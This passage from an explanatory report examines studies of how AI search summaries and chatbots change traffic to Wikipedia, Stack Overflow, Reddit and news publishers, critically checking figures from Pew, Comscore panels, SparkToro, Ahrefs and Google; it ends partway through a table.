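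A loss of 15% or more is much harder to explain. Even if every US Google search in 2024 had shown a summary, the formula gives a loss of at most 14.4%, less than the Japanese comparison's 16.5%. The April estimate is even harder to explain, because it was a share of all page views, including some that never came from a search. Each summary would have to deter far more than 40% of Wikipedia's would-be visitors, or something else must have made traffic to the language editions diverge.

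### Questions that programmers stopped asking

Asking a question on a forum, unlike reading a Wikipedia article, puts people in touch with one another. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's technical questions, was an early test of whether chatbots replace that contact. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared the site with forums that ChatGPT should have affected less, including Russian and Chinese equivalents whose users had limited access to it. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those forums.

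Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, also found a decline, in both visits and questions. It was mostly among newer users, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among experienced and inexperienced ones. The difference matters because a beginner who asks a chatbot about a common error may miss only a link to an old answer, while an expert with an unusual problem gives up a conversation that might have produced a new one.

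The decline since then has been much larger than 25%. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives monthly totals from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

That is a fall of more than 99% in under four years. The totals leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true decline is probably steeper.

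But Stack Overflow was shrinking before ChatGPT, and lost almost half its monthly questions between 2014 and 2022. If it had kept shrinking at the same average rate, it would still have received about 80,000 questions in September 2026. This crude projection can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to AI. A forum with fewer visitors gives slower answers, which drives away more visitors, so an initial loss of visitors to ChatGPT could have grown on its own. The controlled comparison covers only the first six months.

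In a reply reported in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's senior vice-president for community argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. That may be true of the old answers, which people can still read on the site or get from a chatbot, but access to those answers doesn't restore the contact between someone with a problem and someone willing to help.

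### More comments on Reddit

Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic, seems to have gained from AI Overviews. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) tracked 105,012 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. About a third were adult communities, which they used as the unaffected group because Google's policy on sexual content keeps AI Overviews from citing them, though Google still lists them in its ordinary results. They dated the start of the effect to August 15, 2024, when AI Overviews first expanded beyond the United States.

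Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the communities that AI Overviews could cite and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult communities. The difference between these changes is 12.6 comments a day, or 12.0% of the citable communities' starting level. The same calculation for the number of people commenting gives 12.4%. Because the two percentages are close, the extra comments seem to come from additional people rather than from regulars writing more.

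This estimate again uses the subtraction method. Comparing percentages instead would give a rise of about 22% in comments and 14% in commenters, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. More than a quarter of the measured gain in comments comes from the decline in the adult communities. If those communities shrank for reasons specific to them, the true gain is smaller. Zhang and colleagues argue that they were roughly stable and that state age-verification laws in the US didn't apply to Reddit. They also tested three earlier events that might have caused the rise, including Reddit's licensing deal with Google, and found no sign that any of them had started it.

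Besides comments, the researchers counted new posts, the closest equivalent to questions on Stack Overflow, and found no clear effect. A comment is often a reply to someone else's question, so the increase in comments may come largely from people who arrived through Google and joined an existing conversation. The increase also doesn't prove that Reddit had more readers, since many people read without writing.

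### Why the effects point in different directions

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of content. A summary can tell readers all they need to know about when a treaty was signed, but it can't fully convey what thirty people have to say about moving to Paris with small children, so it may attract readers to the discussion. To test this, they had an AI model sort the communities by whether a reader could get most of their value without any interaction. Those that depended on discussion gained about 17.6 comments a day, and the more factual ones 7.7. Because these are absolute numbers, part of the difference could reflect how busy the communities were to begin with.

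The factual Reddit communities also gained, which content type alone wouldn't predict given Wikipedia's losses. Links may help explain the difference. Early ChatGPT sent nobody to Stack Overflow, whereas the links in an AI Overview can introduce people to a forum they had never heard of. Small and medium-sized Reddit communities had the largest percentage gains, which is consistent with people discovering them through these links.

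Links can't be the full explanation either. Burtch and colleagues found that Reddit's communities for software developers did not decline after ChatGPT's release, although their members could use it just as Stack Overflow's users could. They credit Reddit's stronger "social fabric". People who come for company as well as answers have a reason to stay when they can get the answers elsewhere.

The researchers also counted different things, which may matter as much as any of this. The Wikipedia study counts arrivals from search, the Stack Overflow totals count questions, and the Reddit study counts comments and commenters. AI Overviews could reduce the number of people who open a Reddit thread and still increase the number who reply, if they deter readers in a hurry but attract those more interested in the thread. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people restricted to AI Mode clicked less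 on Reddit, though AI Mode is a different product from AI Overviews.

Zhang and colleagues also found that after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025, the extra gain in discussion-based communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for commenters. They suggest that readers who can ask follow-up questions have less need to visit the forum. Still, they estimate that both types of community had between four and five more comments a day than they would have had without either feature. The AI Mode results rest on about four months of data, and Google gave the feature to everyone at once, so other changes that autumn could have contributed.

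### Websites that could leave but stayed

In 2026, website owners became free to act on their own view of whether AI Overviews help them. Until then, a site could keep its pages out of the summaries only by leaving Google Search or by removing the text previews under its search listings, which reduces clicks. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from its AI features without a penalty in ordinary search. Google made the resulting setting available to some UK sites on June 17 and to all websites worldwide on August 31. The setting excludes a site from AI Overviews and AI Mode together.

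Liu looked for opt-outs among sites that already told AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away, because these were the most likely to want to opt out. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so he inferred its use from citations. A site that has opted out should still appear in the ordinary results but not in the summaries. One search consultancy, Zyppy, announced that it had opted out for most of September, and its citations stopped, which suggests that the method can detect an opt-out.

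There was little sign of other sites opting out. A week after the setting opened, AI Overviews were still citing more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers. Each of these sites had at least 50 recorded citations, so the result may not apply to sites that Google rarely cites. A second dataset, which includes smaller sites and runs to mid-November, shows no rise in the share that go uncited. Among 423 large blocking sites that Liu could follow individually, one fell to zero citations. Reuters ranked on 108 results pages in November and the summaries cited it on none of them, but it hasn't said whether it used the setting.

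He also ran a difference-in-differences comparison between sites that block Google's AI-training crawler and sites that block no AI crawlers. After August 31, the rate at which the summaries cited the blocking sites fell from 45.0% to 44.4%, while the rate for the other sites fell from 50.3% to 48.1%. After adjustment for rank and search term, the blocking sites gained 1.1 percentage points relative to the others. They were already gaining before the change, and allowing for that trend reduces the gain to 0.3 points, with a margin from about −0.9 to 1.5. If 3% of the blocking sites had opted out, their citation rate would have dropped by about 1.3 points, so it looks unlikely that even that many did, unless other sites were opting out at a similar rate.

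One explanation is that citations bring a site some clicks and keep its name in view. Refusing to supply training data doesn't reduce a site's visits, so an owner can sensibly refuse that and still want to appear in the answer. Many of the blocks also aren't strong statements of principle, since nearly two-thirds of the sites that block Google's training crawler do so through a one-click option from the internet company Cloudflare.

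Sites may also stay because no site gains by leaving on its own. Google would still show the summary, using a competitor's page instead. In an invented example, a recipe site gets 20 visits from every 100 searches when there is no summary, 12 when a summary cites it and 11 when a summary cites only its rivals. The site has lost eight visits to the summaries and would lose one more by opting out. All the recipe sites together might do better by leaving, if Google then had too little material for a summary, but no single site can make that happen. The decision to stay is therefore compatible with Agarwal and Sen's finding that summaries take clicks away, because their experiment removed the whole summary, while opting out removes only one site from it.

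Eleven weeks may be too short for publishers to decide whether to opt out. Large publishers have to weigh the risk and run trials, and a Reuters executive said in June that the company would probably test the setting. Others may be negotiating with Google or waiting to see what happens to the first sites that leave. The trade press reports that Google pays about a hundred invited publishers whose work contributes to its AI answers, but those payments can't explain why thousands of smaller sites stayed.

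Liu's tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. Part of the answer may come after March 2027, the regulator's deadline for Google to let publishers withhold individual pages. A newspaper that wouldn't risk withholding its whole site might then withhold a few investigations and compare their traffic with the rest.

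## Browsing records: how often a search or chat leads to a visit

Browsing records include the questions that led to no visit, which researchers can't see when they count visits to Wikipedia or comments on Reddit. Research firms recruit people who agree to run software that logs the pages they open, so an economist can see which website someone visited after asking a question, or that they visited none. But these people decide for themselves when to search and when to ask a chatbot, so the records are better for measuring how often people go on to a website than for working out what an AI answer changed.

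### Reconstructing a ChatGPT session

Shi and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Google using records from Comscore, a firm that tracks the browsing of a large panel of US households. The November 2026 version of their paper covers desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. The records include the address and time of each request a browser made, but not what people asked ChatGPT or what it answered.

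One conversation can appear in such a log many times, because the browser requests it again whenever the user reloads it or comes back to it. ChatGPT's website gives each conversation its own identifier, so the researchers could group these requests. They counted a new session when more than an hour passed between loads of the same conversation, a limit that fits the data reasonably well. The median gap was 13 seconds when a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, and 82 minutes when it had opened another conversation in between. Halving the limit would have added only 4.9% to the number of sessions.

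They counted a referral when a page on an outside website loaded with a referrer header naming ChatGPT or Google. They excluded Google's own services, such as Docs and Drive, and 147 domains that mostly handle logins, advertising and other background work. They attributed each referral to the last ChatGPT conversation the household had loaded or to its last Google search. This method misses visits that arrived without the header, but the undercount should be limited because the data cover only desktop computers, where ChatGPT normally sends one.

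### 5% of chats and 31% of searches

| | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of use | One query | One session |
| Queries or sessions | 61,689,308 | 409,133 |
| Visits to outside websites | 31,464,344 | 168,111 |
| Referral incidence | 31.1% | 5.4% |
| Households using the service | 291,747 | 56,578 |
| Households with no referral in ten months | 9.6% | 74.4% |

ChatGPT's monthly referral incidence rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% while OpenAI was extending ChatGPT Search to more users. Paying subscribers got it in October 2024, free users with an account in December, and people without an account in February 2025.

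Comparing ChatGPT sessions with single Google queries favors ChatGPT, because a session may contain a dozen messages, any of which could lead to a visit. Matching the units more closely widens the gap. In July 2025, the only month with good data on individual messages, a referral followed 1.3% of ChatGPT messages. When Shi and colleagues grouped Google queries into search sessions, between 55% and 83% of sessions led to a visit, depending on what else the household was browsing at the time. For ChatGPT sessions, the range was about 4% to 13%.

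Different users might explain the gap between the two services, so the researchers looked only at households that used both in the same week. Across those households and weeks, referral incidence averaged 8.1% for ChatGPT and 39.6% for Google, and the gap was still 29 percentage points after they adjusted for household and week. It also barely changed when they compared sessions that took place amid similar browsing.

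The same household may still bring different tasks to each service. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter has no reason to visit a website afterwards. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) recorded the full text of conversations in a separate panel of 308 Chrome users and classified about 32% of the conversations as requests to create something. ChatGPT also answers many questions without looking anything up. *Answering Without Referring*, the July 2026 version of Shi and colleagues' paper, cites a Semrush estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries in February 2026. If all the referrals had come from that share of the sessions, about 16% of those sessions would have led to a visit, which is half of Google's figure. The mix of tasks probably explains much of the gap, but not all of it.

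Of the ChatGPT households, 74.4% never followed a link, mostly because they used ChatGPT so little. ChatGPT households averaged about seven recorded sessions in ten months, while Google households averaged 211 queries. If every session had a 5.4% chance of leading to a visit, a household with seven sessions would have a 68% chance of never making one (0.946⁷ ≈ 0.68), so the household figure adds little to the per-session rate.

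### Visits per session and sessions with a visit

ChatGPT's 168,111 visits come to 0.41 per session, and Google's 31,464,344 come to 0.51 per query. These rates are close, although referral incidence in the same table differs almost sixfold.

Both can be right if a few sessions produce many visits each. Suppose 5 of 100 chats lead to 8 visits each, while 31 of 100 searches lead to one or two each. The chats produce 40 visits and the searches about 50. A publisher that sells advertising might care mainly about those totals. Someone studying how often people look beyond the answer would care that 95 of the 100 chats ended without a visit.

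In the actual data, though, the 0.41 is suspect. About 22,000 ChatGPT sessions had a referral, so if every visit belonged to one of them, each would have led to 7.6 visits on average, compared with 1.6 for each Google query that led to a visit. That is high for an average, even though some people do open eight sources in one sitting. Shi and colleagues describe how they assigned visits to sessions, but they don't say that every visit was matched to a session.

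Many households' conversations probably went unrecorded. In the part of the panel that stayed active throughout, 9,481 households visited ChatGPT's website, but only 55.5% ever loaded a conversation while logged in, and 3.7% loaded one without an account. A household whose conversations went unrecorded could still click a link, which would add to the count of visits but not to the count of sessions. The 0.41 is therefore a poor estimate of how many visits a chat produces, because its denominator may be missing many sessions. The 5.4% doesn't have this flaw, since its numerator and denominator both come from recorded sessions, but it can't cover the missing conversations.

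Gholami and colleagues write that chatbots and search engines send users to outside websites "at comparable rates", which seems to contradict the sixfold gap. But they study the traffic that follows a prompt or a query, which may include websites people reach by typing an address or opening a bookmark. If it does, they would count an outward visit when someone finishes with ChatGPT and goes to check the football scores, even though ChatGPT didn't refer them to the site.

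High search volume likewise doesn't imply many website visits. Shi and colleagues note OpenAI's claim in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. If ChatGPT handled 20 searches for every 100 on Google, and both led to visits at the rates in the Comscore data, about one ChatGPT search would lead to a website for every 31 Google searches that did. The real ratio could be better for websites, because ChatGPT's 5.4% visit rate includes sessions in which it never searched the web. It could also be worse, if OpenAI counts each message separately.

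### Which websites get the visits

ChatGPT refers users to a different mix of websites than Google does. Shi and colleagues sorted the most-visited destinations by content and by how they earn money, then compared each category's share of referrals from the two services.

| Type of website | ChatGPT share minus Google share (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Reference and knowledge | +13.1 |
| Online tools and software | +8.8 |
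| Academic research | +5.4 |
| Developer and technical | +4.7 |
| Social media | −15.7 |
| Funded by advertising (any content) | −27.5 |

Google sent 187 times as many referrals as ChatGPT in this panel, so even a category whose share of ChatGPT's referrals was twice its share of Google's would get more than 90 times as many visits from Google as from ChatGPT.

The labels are also imperfect. The AI model GPT-4o assigned them, and one of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the websites. The two sets of labels matched on type of content for 79. Agreement was poor for reference sites, where the researcher agreed with only about half of the model's labels, but the sample included just 11 such sites. The broad pattern held when the researchers added websites that the model had labelled with lower confidence.

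Small publishers may also want to know whether ChatGPT sends everyone to the same few places. The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each website's share of visits. Shi and colleagues use a version adjusted for the number of websites:

H* = (Σs² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

Here s is one website's share of the referrals and n is the number of websites. If two websites split the referrals equally, the index is 0. If one gets 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.64, and it approaches 1 as one website's share approaches 100%.

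Across all households, the index was 0.0191 for Google and 0.0055 for ChatGPT. Google's referrals were about as concentrated as if 52 websites shared them equally, and ChatGPT's as if 182 did. Gholami and colleagues also found that traffic from chatbots was no more concentrated than traffic from search.

Within a single household and week, however, ChatGPT's referrals were no more spread out than Google's, and in weeks with at least five referrals from each service, they were more concentrated. One household may keep returning to a site about programming and another to a site about heart disease, so their combined visits look diverse even though each household goes to very few sites.

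### Whether people search less after taking up a chatbot

A chatbot can also reduce visits by replacing the Google searches that would have led to them. Three teams have looked for this in Comscore's records, each comparing people who had started using a chatbot with people who would start later. All three dated the start to the first of three consecutive weeks of use. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) covers the earliest users, at a time when chatbots rarely looked anything up and gave almost no links.

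| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 | 1,008 |
| When they adopted | December 2022 to December 2023 | August 2023 to January 2024 | Late October 2024 to July 2025 |
| Searches soon after adoption | No clear change | Brief rise | About 9 more a week in the first four weeks |
| Searches later on | Down 21.7%, starting around week 20 | Gradual decline, imprecisely measured | Down about 39% in weeks 20 to 30 |

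The results conflict less than they seem to, because Gholami and colleagues followed people for only 12 weeks after adoption and could not have seen a decline that began in week 20. They found that adopters visited a wider range of websites, and that this increase in variety lasted longer than the rise in searching.

Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as the time people take to learn what a chatbot is good for. The kinds of search that fell support the idea that chatbots replaced some of them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, searches containing words such as "how" or "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a website's name held steady. If people had simply used their computers less, both kinds of search should have fallen. Traffic to the 500 largest websites did not decline significantly, but page requests to small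 websites, which together made up a quarter of all traffic, fell by 41.8%.

Adoption still may not have caused the whole decline. People often take up a new tool when they have something new to do. Someone who starts looking for a job may search more and try ChatGPT, then stop both after finding one. Shi and colleagues raise this possibility, and the early rise in searches fits it. Like Padilla and colleagues, they measure changes from the week before adoption. If the job hunt had already begun that week, a return to normal would look like a decline. Neither team found signs of a rise before adoption, but a short one would be hard to detect.

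Padilla and colleagues checked whether adoption changed visits to email, shopping and news sites, since a general change in computer use should show up there. From week 20 onwards, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out such a change. It is a fall of 778 page requests a week, from an average of 649, with a standard error of 825. That is compatible with these visits disappearing or more than doubling.

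Gholami and colleagues found that people made about 6.6 more searches in a week when they used a chatbot once than in a week when they didn't use one. The single chat is unlikely to have caused the extra searches, because people do more of both in a busy week.

### When OpenAI chose the date

On February 5, 2025, OpenAI made web search available to everyone using ChatGPT without an account, so these users didn't choose when they got it. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that used ChatGPT this way with 429 that had used Google's chatbot Gemini but not ChatGPT. Recorded use of ChatGPT rose in the first group, but the estimated change in ordinary searches was zero, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction.

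The average may hide a difference between light and heavy searchers. Households that had searched less than the median cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or about 36%, while the researchers detected no change among the others. However, recorded ChatGPT use in the lighter group rose by only 0.11 sessions a week, so each extra session would have had to replace 34 searches to account for the drop. The true increase in use was probably larger, because the records miss most conversations held without an account, but it would have to be many times larger to make that ratio plausible. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they chose both the method and the split after trying alternatives.

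Their July version had reported that wider access to ChatGPT Search cut ordinary searches by 9.4% on average, and by 17% after 20 weeks. It combined all three extensions of access and compared the affected households with ones that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. People who already use an AI assistant may have been moving away from Google anyway, so Gemini users are the fairer comparison. The average effect disappeared in the newer version, which suggests that the July estimate at least partly reflected that shift.

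### What people clicked in Pew's panel

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) addresses the narrower question of what people do right after they see a page of Google results. The 900 US adults it followed made 68,879 different searches in March 2025. The panel was built to represent the country, which is an advantage over volunteers who answer an advertisement.

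| What the person did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The remaining visits, about two-thirds of the total, ended with the person searching again or going to some other page without clicking a result.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the same researchers later tested whether the kind of query or individual users' habits could explain the gap in clicks. They report that the gap remained after they allowed for both, though it was smaller for longer queries.

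Pew's method probably undercounts clicks. The tracking software logged the addresses people visited but not the results pages they saw, so Pew reran the searches in April and checked whether the next address each person visited appeared in the new results. If a link clicked in March had dropped off the page by then, Pew would have recorded the click as a departure to "a different site". The delay also affects the comparison between pages with and without a summary. If Google added a summary between March and April, Pew misclassified the original page, and such errors tend to make a real difference look smaller.

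Pew also counted only the next action and only the first three sources in a summary. Someone who read the summary, checked their email and then came back to open a source counted as not having clicked. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks on cited sources directly in their experiment and found them somewhat more common, but still rare.

Pew's figures for ending a session need the most care, because Pew counted a session as over when the person left the browser for five seconds or more. That includes people who found their answer, gave up, or paused to reply to a message. So the figures don't show that a quarter of people who see a summary stop looking for information.

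Pixel Envy's blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* raises a different objection, that some pages without an AI summary have a featured snippet (a passage Google copies from a website) or another feature that answers the question on the spot. Pew's comparison therefore can't show whether AI summaries keep more people on Google than those older features did. It compares two kinds of Google page in 2025, both of which may already have reduced clicks.

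Measuring whole browsing sessions can even reverse the result. In Gholami and colleagues' panel, people visited an average of 17.2 websites in search sessions with an AI Overview and 12.1 in those without. The researchers suggest that summaries save time, which people then spend on other websites. But a session counted as having an AI Overview if one appeared at any point, so sessions with more searches were more likely to qualify, and those sessions also tend to include more websites. Adjusting for session length reduced the difference to about two websites but did not remove this problem. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which summaries reduced clicks, is better evidence of the summaries' effect because it was randomized.

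### Three answers to one question

How often does a Google search lead to an outside website? The studies give answers ranging from one in seven to two in five.

| Source | Period | Divided by | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | March 2025 | Visits to a results page | The next page matches a link on the results page | About 14% |
| Shi and colleagues | October 2024 to July 2025 | Loads of a results page | A visit with Google as referrer before the next search | 31% |
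| Agarwal and Sen, control group | January and February 2026 | Searches | A recorded click to an outside website, excluding advertisements | About 40% |

(Pew's 14% combines its figures for pages with and without a summary, in proportion to how often summaries appeared.)

Differences in method and in the people studied must affect these numbers more than AI Overviews do, so the numbers don't show a trend. AI Overviews were more than twice as common in the 2026 experiment as in Pew's data, which should have made clicks rarer, but the experiment has the highest share of searches with a click. For comparison, SparkToro's estimate for early 2026, which UCLA Anderson Review cites, implies a share of 32%.

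Pew's figure is low partly because it counted visits to a results page instead of searches. Its panel made 91,121 such visits for 68,879 different searches, because people reload the page, return to it or repeat a search. Dividing the clicks by the number of different searches would raise the share to about 18%. Matching against April's results and the rule about the next action probably account for much of the remaining difference. Shi and colleagues instead counted any visit that Google referred before the household's next search, even if the person did something else first.

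The gap between 31% and 40% could come largely from how the figures were averaged. The 31% pools all queries, so the households that search the most influence it the most. When Shi and colleagues looked at households that also used ChatGPT and weighted them equally in each week, Google's share was 39.6%, almost the same as in the experiment.

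## Traffic figures from websites and analytics firms

Publishers and analytics firms can count visits to thousands of websites, far more than any research panel covers. But like the Wikipedia counts, their records leave out everyone who saw a link and didn't open it.

### The reported declines

The table gives the main figures reported in 2026. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports the figure from Chartbeat, which sells software that counts readers on publishers' websites. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) gives the figure for Ziff Davis, a large US publisher. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) charts Similarweb's estimates for news sites. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, gave its figure to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), according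 to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The last row is from SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click*.

| Figure | What it measures | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% fall | Referrals from Google Search | Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| About 37% fall | Unpaid referrals from Google | Ziff Davis's own sites | Reported in November 2026 |
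| 30% fall | All visits, from any source | Top US news sites | November 2024 to August 2026 |
| Fall of up to 89% | Click-through rate | DMG Media's sites | 2025 |
| 68% | Share of Google searches without a click | Similarweb's US panel | January to April 2026 |

Only the first two rows measure roughly the same thing. The Similarweb comparison starts at a peak in the month of a US presidential election, so visits would probably have fallen afterwards anyway. DMG Media's 89% is the largest fall it reported, not an average. The trade group Digital Content Next collected Google traffic losses from 19 members for May and June 2025. They ranged from 1% to 25%, and citing only the largest loss would have misrepresented most of those members.

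Chartbeat has published several figures for overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that Google Search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) gives 34% for December to December. The 40% fall to July 2026 was twice as steep as the previous year's, which implies that the earlier fall was about 20%. A site that lost 20% and then 40% would have lost 52% of its original visits, not 60%.

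The effect of lost search referrals on a publisher's income depends on how much of that income comes from search. In late 2025 Ziff Davis estimated that about 17.5% of its revenue did, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. If that income fell in proportion to referrals, a 37% drop in referrals would cost the company about 6.5% of its revenue.

SparkToro's 68% figure is based on a different definition of a click from the one in the studies above. SparkToro counts a visit to YouTube or Google Maps as a click, although the user is still on a Google service. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Traffic To Open Web Drops To 23%, Data Shows* reported that only 232 clicks per 1,000 searches reached what SparkToro calls the open web. On phones, SparkToro treated a search as over after ten seconds of inactivity, so someone who read a summary for 15 seconds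 and then opened a source may have been counted as not clicking. Phones make up two-thirds of the estimate. The estimate also omits Google's phone app, where SparkToro expects clicks to be even rarer.

The long-term trend is uncertain. SparkToro's earlier figures for the share of Google searches without clicks were 49% in 2019, 64.8% in 2020 and 58.5% in 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand*. The data came from different firms' panels, which may explain the dip. SparkToro's 2026 post also gives the rise since 2024 as 7.5 percentage points in one passage and 9.5 in another, because it uses two starting points for 2024. It gives the increase from about 45% to 68% over ten years as 33.8%, which is the change divided by the final figure. Dividing by the starting figure gives about 51%.

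SparkToro thinks AI Overviews almost certainly drove the recent rise. It says they appear on at least 20% of searches and cut clicks by nearly 60%. If those searches had previously led to a click as often as others, AI Overviews on 20% of searches would account for about five percentage points of the rise.

### What Google says about clicks

In its August 2025 post, Google called total clicks "relatively stable" and higher in quality. It said outside reports of steep losses rested on flawed methods, isolated examples or declines that began before its AI features. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* objects that the post contains no figures. It adds that if people are searching more than ever, as Google also says, a stable number of clicks means fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen's April figures imply that summaries cut clicks across all searches by about 15%, so searches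 would have to rise by about 18% to keep total clicks the same.

Google's total covers every kind of website, so it could also hold steady while publishers lose many clicks to shops or forums. The claim about quality has less support, since Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no sign that the lost clicks were worse than the rest.

Google has more recently given a rough number of clicks but no comparison with earlier years. According to Southern (2026), in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data*, Google executive Nick Fox said in July 2026 that the AI features send websites billions of clicks a week, but nobody outside the company can check this figure.

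Loew (2026), in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates*, repeated the claim for Google on December 1 and added that half of the sites that appear daily in the AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Google Search overall. The other half therefore do no better there. The claim also counts every site equally, regardless of how many readers it has. And the overall rate includes ordinary results far down the page, which few people click, so a site with a link near the top can exceed that rate in the AI features and still get fewer clicks than it would with no summary.

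Early checks by outsiders were less favourable. Southern (2026), in *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR*, reported that ten sites' combined click-through rate in the AI features was less than half their rate in web search. Wilson-Beales found that most of the sites he could examine did worse in the AI features, but cautioned that they aren't a fair sample of the web. Both checks are too small to refute a claim about half of all such sites.

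### Search Console's AI report

These checks became possible because Google had just added clicks to the AI report in Search Console. When Google launched the report for some sites on June 3, 2026, the report showed only impressions, which owners could break down by page, country, device and date, according to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). Southern (2026) reported in *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* that all sites had access by August 31.

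Impressions alone can be misleading. *Ziff Davis Google Referrals* (Torossian, 2026) reports that Ziff Davis received 2.7 billion impressions in Google's AI features while its referrals from Google fell by more than a third. AI impressions rose on all the sites Wilson-Beales checked, while click-through rates mostly fell.

The way Google counts impressions also affects the click-through rate. Google's *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, a help page that predates the click data, says that two links to one site in the same AI feature count as one impression in the chart for the whole site, while the table of individual pages counts each page separately. If an answer links to three of a site's pages and the reader opens one, the click-through rate for that answer is 100% for the site but one in three across the individual pages.

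Owners still can't use the report to compare AI Overviews with AI Mode, because it combines them. Wilson-Beales also points out that Google doesn't say whether AI clicks include clicks on Top Stories, a row of news headlines that can appear inside an AI Overview as well as on ordinary results pages. If they do, some newspapers' rates may look high because of a feature that existed long before the summaries. Owners have to export the figures by hand, since Google hasn't made them available to outside software, and this makes it harder for analysts to pool data from many sites.

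The UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI features, though Google may combine the figures for different features. Google must also supply referral data that help publishers judge the quality of the visits. The CMA requires Google to publish compliance reports, with supporting data, every six months for the first year.

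### How Ahrefs arrived at 58%

Ahrefs sells search marketing software, so worries about lost clicks are good for its business, but it published enough detail for anyone to check its best-known figure. *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026) compares 150,000 search terms that brought up an AI Overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that did not. It gives the top result's average click-through rate on desktop computers for each group, before AI Overviews existed and two years later.

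| Click-through rate of the top result | December 2023 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms without an AI Overview | 7.57% | 3.89% | −49% |
| Terms with an AI Overview in 2025 | 7.26% | 1.57% | −78% |

Law assumes that without AI Overviews, the second group's rate would have fallen by the same percentage as the first group's. It would then have been

7.26% × (3.89 ÷ 7.57) = 3.73%.

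The actual rate of 1.57% is 58% below that forecast. This calculation uses difference-in-differences in percentages, as did the October version of the Wikipedia study. Subtracting percentage points instead gives an expected rate of 3.58% and a reduction of 56%. The two methods give similar results because the groups started at almost the same level, unlike English and German Wikipedia.

The 58% reduction in clicks is relative to the forecast for 2025, not to past clicks, so Law misdescribes it by writing that for every 100 clicks a top page could historically earn, Google now "keeps" 58. Of every 100 clicks in 2023, about 22 remained in 2025. By Ahrefs' method, AI Overviews account for 30 of the 78 lost clicks, and whatever also reduced clicks on other searches accounts for 48 or 49.

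The result depends on how many clicks the second group would have lost without AI Overviews. Google chose which searches got a summary, and it may have chosen those that people were already taking to chatbots. If the second group would have lost 64% anyway, instead of 49%, the estimated effect would be about 40%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The two studies could also both be right, because this Ahrefs figure covers only the top result, where the experiment found the largest losses. Ahrefs' estimate is also smaller for lower results, falling to 19% for the tenth.

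Search Console data on the "top position" also need caution. *Google Position 1 CTR fell 44% in 2026* (Goodwin, 2026) reports a November 2026 study which found that the top result's click-through rate had fallen 44% that year. That average combines an 88% fall on desktop with a 3% fall on phones. On desktop, the second result now has a higher rate than the first, which would be a strange change in people's habits. The reason may be that links inside a summary at the top of the page count as top-position impressions, which would lower the average even if people clicked the first ordinary result as often as before. Any such effect would also exaggerate Ahrefs' 58% figure.

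### More impressions, the same clicks

The search marketing agency Seer Interactive tracks its clients' results, and its *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and 5.47 million queries. In October 2025, the click-through rate fell by half for informational queries where an AI summary cited the client.

| Month in 2025 | Impressions | Clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 15,797,234 | 398,798 | 2.52% |
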